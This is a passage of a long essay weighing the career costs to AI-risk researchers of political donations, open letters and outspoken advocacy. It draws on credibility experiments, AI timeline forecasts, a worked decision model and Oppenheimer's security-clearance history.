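All four signatories of the 2024 letter who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, but two years later hundreds of their colleagues openly signed a statement. Two of the seven people who signed the 2024 letter by name also appear on the list of signatories reproduced in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) from the statement's website. Neel Nanda still works at Google, and Daniel Ziegler, formerly of OpenAI, is now at Anthropic, so signing an unwelcome letter did not shut either of them out of the industry.

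TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter about military AI that employees signed without their employers' approval. Google signed its Pentagon deal anyway. Large numbers don't protect employees who go beyond signing, either. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-in protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

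Even in July 2026, almost a quarter of the statement's signatories stayed anonymous. They did not give their reasons. They may not have been sure of their employers' approval when they signed, and that approval would not bind a future employer or a government official who disliked the statement.

An employer's approval also covers only the words it approved. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause. Anyone who did want one had to say so alone. A person gives up almost nothing by signing such a letter, and one signature gives the public almost no information. The letter carried weight because so many workers at different companies signed it. Kokotajlo, who had published his own guesses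 of how governments would handle AI, became noticeably more hopeful after it appeared.

### Whether advocacy costs a scientist credibility

Many researchers also fear that people will stop trusting their research if they campaign. Experimental evidence is somewhat reassuring, as long as they campaign for a policy and not for a party.

In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. The post came in six versions, from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five of them, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations. They found him less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations. None of the versions changed their trust in climate scientists generally.

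With about 200 readers for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a penalty smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. It is good evidence against a collapse in trust, but weaker evidence that advocacy carries no penalty. The nuclear result is also a reason for caution, because readers may have objected to a policy they disliked or did not expect from a climate scientist. An AI researcher who calls for better testing probably risks losing less trust than one who calls for a ban on new data centres, though nobody has run the same experiment on AI.

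The harm from supporting a party is clearer. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In an experiment published in 2023, the economist Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told some of more than 4,000 Americans about the endorsement and gave the others unrelated information. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less, and were about 38% less likely to ask for its articles about Covid vaccines, than Trump supporters who had not heard. They also lost some trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and the endorsement had little effect on what anyone thought of the candidates.

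In the working paper *Politicized Scientists*, Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked Americans to rate invented academics whose posts ranged from neutral to strongly political. Respondents rated the neutral academics as the most credible. The stronger the political message, the less respondents trusted the academic and wanted to read their work, especially when the respondents supported the other side. The study also surveyed a sample of journalists, who decide whose expertise reaches the public.

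For somebody who works on AI risk, these studies suggest that signing "Pacing the Frontier" would do less harm to their reputation than publicly endorsing Alex Bores. A donation may also do less harm than an endorsement because it is less visible. But the studies measure only what strangers think minutes after reading a short text. A congressional aide who has worked with an analyst for two years has much better evidence of whether the analyst is fair, and may forgive an opinion that a stranger would not. However, an aide who does object can stop calling the analyst.

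Speakers' personal conduct affects how much people believe them. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found in 2016 that Americans rated climate researchers as less credible, and were less inclined to follow their advice, when they learned that the researchers used a lot of energy themselves. Resignations may work in a similar way. Coxon pointed out to Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he had left before his shares vested, which answered the common suspicion that warnings from AI companies are marketing. The mockery over his OpenAI shares fits the same pattern, and so does his decision to give the money away. A resignation is therefore persuasive partly because of what the person gives up, and a protest that required no sacrifice would probably convince fewer people.

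### How plainly to speak to politicians

Nate Soares thinks that most people in AI policy say too little of what they believe about the danger. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. In his June 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If the speaker seems embarrassed to mention extinction, listeners learn to see the idea as embarrassing. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as a sensible worry that many scientists share.

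Soares's evidence is mostly his own experience. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky had written a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and prominent people outside the field, including former national security officials, agreed to endorse it. Their endorsements show that a blunt message doesn't repel everyone of that kind, but not how many it does repel, because people who disliked the manuscript wouldn't have endorsed it.

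ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, has tried the same approach on a larger scale. Leticia García, one of its policy advisers, reported in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British legislators since late 2024. About a third sat in the House of Commons, about a third in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She found very few were up to date on AI and its risks. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

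Anyone can check the list of supporters, so the campaign shows that a politician can sign a warning about superintelligent AI without becoming an outcast. It also undermines the excuse that lawmakers refuse to hear about extinction. García's account of the meetings is harder to use as evidence, because politicians who agree to a briefing on AI risk are more open to it than those who ignore the invitation, and polite listeners rarely tell a visitor that the meeting went badly. The biggest problem is that nobody gave a comparable group of lawmakers a milder briefing, which might also have won a hundred signatures, or two hundred.

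In their experiment with donors, Kalla and Broockman varied what congressional offices heard about a group before the offices decided whether to meet it. A campaign could similarly vary how directly its invitations mention extinction, then count the meetings and public commitments that follow.

In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In these experiments, at least, a plain warning did not make people less concerned about the problems a more cautious advocate might have raised instead.

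The argument for gradual persuasion is that it builds trust. An adviser who gives an official accurate, useful help on small matters for two years can then raise a large one and expect the official to listen. If the same adviser starts by warning of human extinction, the official may never call again, and may be warier of the next person from that field. Officials also have to defend their decisions to others, so they can more easily act on a modest proposal that fits current events. An adviser who predicts disaster too early or too confidently will have lost their credibility by the time they need it.

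Soares called "Pacing the Frontier" "decent by the standards of 2024" but still an understatement. He compared its opening sentence, which says that a better future is not guaranteed, to an announcement that a new bridge could greatly improve people's commutes, made by engineers who think the bridge might well collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence was too mild and that the phrase "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, but he thought much stronger wording would have lost important signatories.

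An earlier statement casts some doubt on that defence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Hinton, Altman and Amodei all signed it, so they were evidently willing to name the danger in a statement that asked for no particular measure. In 2026 the signatories made a specific request and left out the word extinction. Perhaps fewer of them would have signed a letter that included both, but the two statements suggest that employers worry more about the demand than about the description of the risk.

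Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes his attempt, during his last months there, to persuade Google to refuse any Pentagon contract that did not rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which more than 250 colleagues signed. He wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight arrangements, which a leading expert on military law praised. Finally he wrote to Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, who referred him to two policy officials. According to Turner, they did nothing with the proposal before Google signed. The effort did achieve something, as Dean agreed to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic.

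Turner concludes that powerful insiders tend to keep quiet when it matters. His story is a fair warning to people who stay silent in the hope of using their influence later. But he was opposing a valuable contract, and the government had just punished a company for refusing one, so a louder campaign might have failed too. The letter from nearly 1,000 staff at Google and OpenAI did not prevent the deal either. Turner warns in the full essay that readers cannot verify his accounts of private conversations, and the people he criticises would no doubt describe events differently.

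People can be candid without sounding like Soares. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would mislead a politician by speaking as if it were 90%, or by talking only about deepfakes. In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger candidly gave his own estimate and admitted that his employer had no solution, and he went to work the next day. He could speak this way at little risk to his career because the people above him had said similar things. A civil servant at the federal AI testing centre has no such protection, and even the two former officials who described its troubles to AP would not give their names.

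## How the time left changes the balance

Someone who declines to donate, or who keeps quiet in public, gives up doing some good now for a better chance of a useful job later. This investment in career capital is worthwhile only if the job comes while people in such jobs can still influence what happens with AI. Neyman's rule depends on whether a donor will ever seek a federal job but not on when, although a job in 2028 and a job in 2043 may be worth very different amounts.

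### A model with dates

To put dates into the rule, multiply three numbers for each future year and add up the results:

value of holding back = sum over years of (chance that the window is still open) × (extra chance of being in the job that year because one held back) × (good done in the job that year)

The window is the period in which people can still influence the main decisions about AI. As before, the good done includes only what the person adds beyond what the next-best applicant would do in the job and what the person would do elsewhere.

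Maya, a hypothetical 27-year-old engineer, is considering a $7,000 gift to a candidate much like Bores. She would need a year to prepare for government work, and would then have a 5% chance of being in a government job in any given year. Neyman estimates a 50% chance that the administration discriminates and a 20% chance that the gift would then lose her the job, so not giving would raise her chance of being in government in any given year by half a percentage point. She would do 5 mB of good per year in office during her first ten years, and 50 mB per year after that because she would be far more senior.

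Suppose the short window has an 80% chance of being open in the first year, 50% in the second and 20% in the third, and then closes. The long window stays open for twenty years. The gift also takes time to have an effect, so its 0.7 mB (Neyman's launch-day estimate) is spread evenly over ten years, starting in the second year, when the candidate would take office.

| | Short window | Long window |
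|---|---|---|
| Holding back, years 2–3 | 0.02 mB | 0.05 mB |
| Holding back, years 4–10 | 0 | 0.18 mB |
| Holding back, years 11–20 | 0 | 2.5 mB |
| Holding back, total | 0.02 mB | 2.7 mB |
| The $7,000 gift | 0.05 mB | 0.7 mB |

The gift does nearly three times as much good as holding back if the window is short, but just over a quarter as much if it is long.

If Maya doesn't know which window she faces, the long one matters more because a wrong choice there loses more. Giving would lose about 2 mB if the window were long, while holding back would lose only 0.03 mB if it were short. So giving makes sense only if she is more than 98% sure the window is short. People who favour acting as if time is short would reply that each contribution matters more when it is, because fewer people are prepared. But even if everything done in the short window counted ten times as much, she would still have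 to be about 87% sure.

Almost all the value of holding back comes from Maya's second decade, when she is senior. If she never became more influential and stayed at 5 mB a year, holding back would be worth less than 0.5 mB even over twenty years, and in both cases she should give.

### How long the window may last

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, publishes some of the shortest AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

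The prediction followed an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches the opposite conclusion using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that real research is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The two sides are partly looking at different companies, because Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

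The short forecasts also change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) set out a simple way to estimate the date. Kokotajlo assumed that AI had already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean twenty times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If each doubling took ten months, the date would be early 2030.

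In the same August post, Brendan Halstead gave an Automated Coder only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Three months later he joined the forecast that a stronger system would probably arrive in 2027. A forecast can change this much within a year, but a donation made because of it stays on record.

In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when events take longer. He also notes that companies or governments might agree to slow development, which would lengthen the timelines.

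The window may not close on any of these dates. The newsletter Multiplier argues that people should count the time until the most important decisions, rather than until AI reaches some level of ability. Those decisions could come earlier, if governments settle the rules before the technology matures, or later, if people still have to decide how to use a system that already exists. Maya would also have to guess when they will come, which is another reason to doubt anyone who claims to be 98% sure.

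### Advice on building career capital

80,000 Hours narrowed its work because it thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within several years (*We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). It argued that there was a chance to influence AGI "before laws and norms are set in place". It admitted that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and that people with other expectations about AI could reasonably disagree.

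In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described one scenario with AGI between 2028 and 2030, a slower one in which automated AI research arrives in the early 2030s, and one in which progress stalls for perhaps decades. The more time there is, the better it is for individuals to build career capital and explore.

Todd suggests that which scenario to plan for depends on how established someone is. In 80,000 Hours' transcript, he says that somebody who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Young people may therefore do better to bet on having somewhat more time to prepare, even though they might be too late. Established people have less to gain from preparation and can concentrate on the short scenario.

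He suggests aiming for the year when a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling value of each contribution. Strictly, preparation remains worthwhile for as long as ability grows faster, in proportion, than that value falls. Tenfold growth over a decade is about 26% a year, so waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the value of acting by less than about a fifth. With hundredfold growth, the limit is about 37%. The chance that Maya's short window is open falls by 37.5% between the first and second years and by 60% between the second and third, so even hundredfold growth would not quite justify waiting.

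A LessWrong post, *planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, compares rushing into technical safety research with staying in education to build foundations. It treats short and medium timelines as about equally likely, and gives rushing a guessed impact of 5 units if timelines are short. If staying in education achieved nothing under short timelines, it would have to achieve over 5 units more than rushing under medium timelines to be the better choice.

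One reply is that some career capital becomes useful much sooner than a degree does. Todd has seen many people move into AI risk work within months. He suggests taking a short course, talking to people at possible employers, producing a piece of work to show them, and applying for jobs and fellowships, some of which last only three months. He also warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* similarly allows six to twelve months to become established in policy circles.

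This makes preparation more attractive under short timelines, but it doesn't make a clean donation record more attractive. Someone who has already donated can still learn about AI policy in six months, but they can't remove the donation in that time. A clean record is therefore the part of career capital that is hardest to rebuild quickly.

Another reply is that an emergency makes experienced people more valuable. Carter Mecher, a doctor who had helped write the US government's pandemic plans in the 2000s, was warning federal colleagues about Covid by late January 2020. Few people had thought as much about when to close schools. But the White House did not issue national guidelines on social distancing until 16 March, so his expertise and contacts did not guarantee quick results. In the AI case, years of preparation might prove useful within a few weeks, if the right people are already in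 place and somebody listens to them.

In about 2016, 80,000 Hours made what Todd calls a "mini call to action" on AI. He says that many who followed it now hold senior positions in nonprofits, safety teams and governments, and he almost wishes he had done the same. These careers show that a decade of preparation can be worthwhile, though Todd would be less likely to know about people who followed the advice and then left the field.

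Short timelines also change which donations make sense. The next regular House elections are in November 2028, and the winners take office in January 2029. A new donation to a House candidate can have little effect in Congress before then, so it is a poor choice for someone who expects the main decisions in 2027. Todd mentions METR as a place where money could help soon, because it told him it had about 30 good projects and enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. He doesn't think it is the best option, but a donation to METR would not appear in FEC filings, so it would not add to the donor's political record.

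### How political records age

A donation stays on the public record indefinitely. The FEC's data on individual donors go back to about 1980, and Tony McDonald's lawsuit failed to remove even a $1 gift. But employers may care less about an old gift than a recent one.

The questionnaire in *Considerations around career costs of political donations* implies a guess at how much the harm from a donation fades with time. A $7,000 gift to Bores loses the donor three points, and one comes back after four years, so a third of the harm fades and the rest normally lasts. The author had no data on how vetters treat old donations, so the four-year limit is only a rule of thumb.

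Public statements used to fade into obscurity because people forgot them and searching for them took effort. AI could change this by letting a vetter search years of podcasts and posts in minutes. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Using such tools on job applicants would be a further step, but a remark made today may not stay obscure for twenty years.

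### What 2029 could change

The next president takes office on 20 January 2029. If AI researchers become superhuman in 2027, many of the important decisions will fall within Trump's term, and Neyman's 50% will be too low for the posts that Trump's administration screens. Even if Maya were certain of discrimination, holding back would be worth 0.035 mB in the short window, less than the gift's 0.05 mB.

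Over the long window, Maya's decision depends on presidents nobody can name yet. If her first year is 2027, her senior years begin in 2037. Only Republican administrations have much reason to reject a donor to Democrats, and the White House has changed party at five of the last seven elections. If that pattern continues, the chance of discrimination would reach 50% only if nearly every Republican administration screened donors as this one reportedly does. Holding back stops being worthwhile for her if the chance is below about 13%, which is what it would be if roughly one Republican administration in four screened donors.

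A Democratic victory in 2028 would remove most of the risk from a gift to Bores. It might also create a risk for people who had given to Republicans or worked for Trump, especially if the new administration copied his methods. The new president could restore the old protections for career posts in Schedule Policy/Career, or could keep the power to dismiss their holders at will. Biden revoked the forerunner of that category, Schedule F, two days after taking office in 2021.

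A Republican victory would also leave the penalty uncertain. *Considerations* says that JD Vance's policies would be hard to predict if he won, and that Trump could change his own at any time. A young donor should therefore expect the penalty to vary over a career, and someone whose gift has become a problem may be able to wait a few years for it to ease. Waiting is much worse for someone who expects the chance to influence AI to end before then.

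### Whether an emergency would relax vetting

*Considerations* suggests that an emergency or a national AI project might relax vetting, as the Manhattan Project did for J. Robert Oppenheimer. The author thinks almost all the new jobs would be in the civil service, where donations already matter less.

The history supports part of this. Oppenheimer's wife and brother had been Communist Party members, and he had given money to causes through the party. Army security officers opposed clearing him even after he had begun to run the Los Alamos laboratory. On 20 July 1943 General Leslie Groves ordered them to issue the clearance without delay, regardless of what information they had on him, because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". The army continued to watch him after he was cleared.

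The wartime government made an exception for Oppenheimer, whom it thought it could not replace, but went on rejecting more replaceable people, including some of his students. The army refused his request for David Bohm to join him at Los Alamos. Rossi Lomanitz, another student with left-wing ties, lost his draft exemption in 1943 and had to leave his work on the project.

The exception did not last either. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Its charges included reported payments of $150 a month to the Communist Party until April 1942 and his later opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He replied that he had given the money for particular causes, such as the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War. After a hearing in 1954, the commissioners voted four to one against restoring his clearance. The government did not annul that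 decision until 2022, long after his death.

In 1943, officials knew about Oppenheimer's gifts to the Communist Party and overlooked them. The gifts counted against him more than a decade after he made them, when he was no longer essential and had powerful opponents. A donor to Bores would face less serious consequences, because supporting a candidate for Congress is far milder than giving money to the Communist Party. But Oppenheimer's case gives an ordinary researcher little reason to expect leniency in a crisis. The few very senior experts are the most likely to get an exception, and *Considerations* advises them to keep a clean record anyway.
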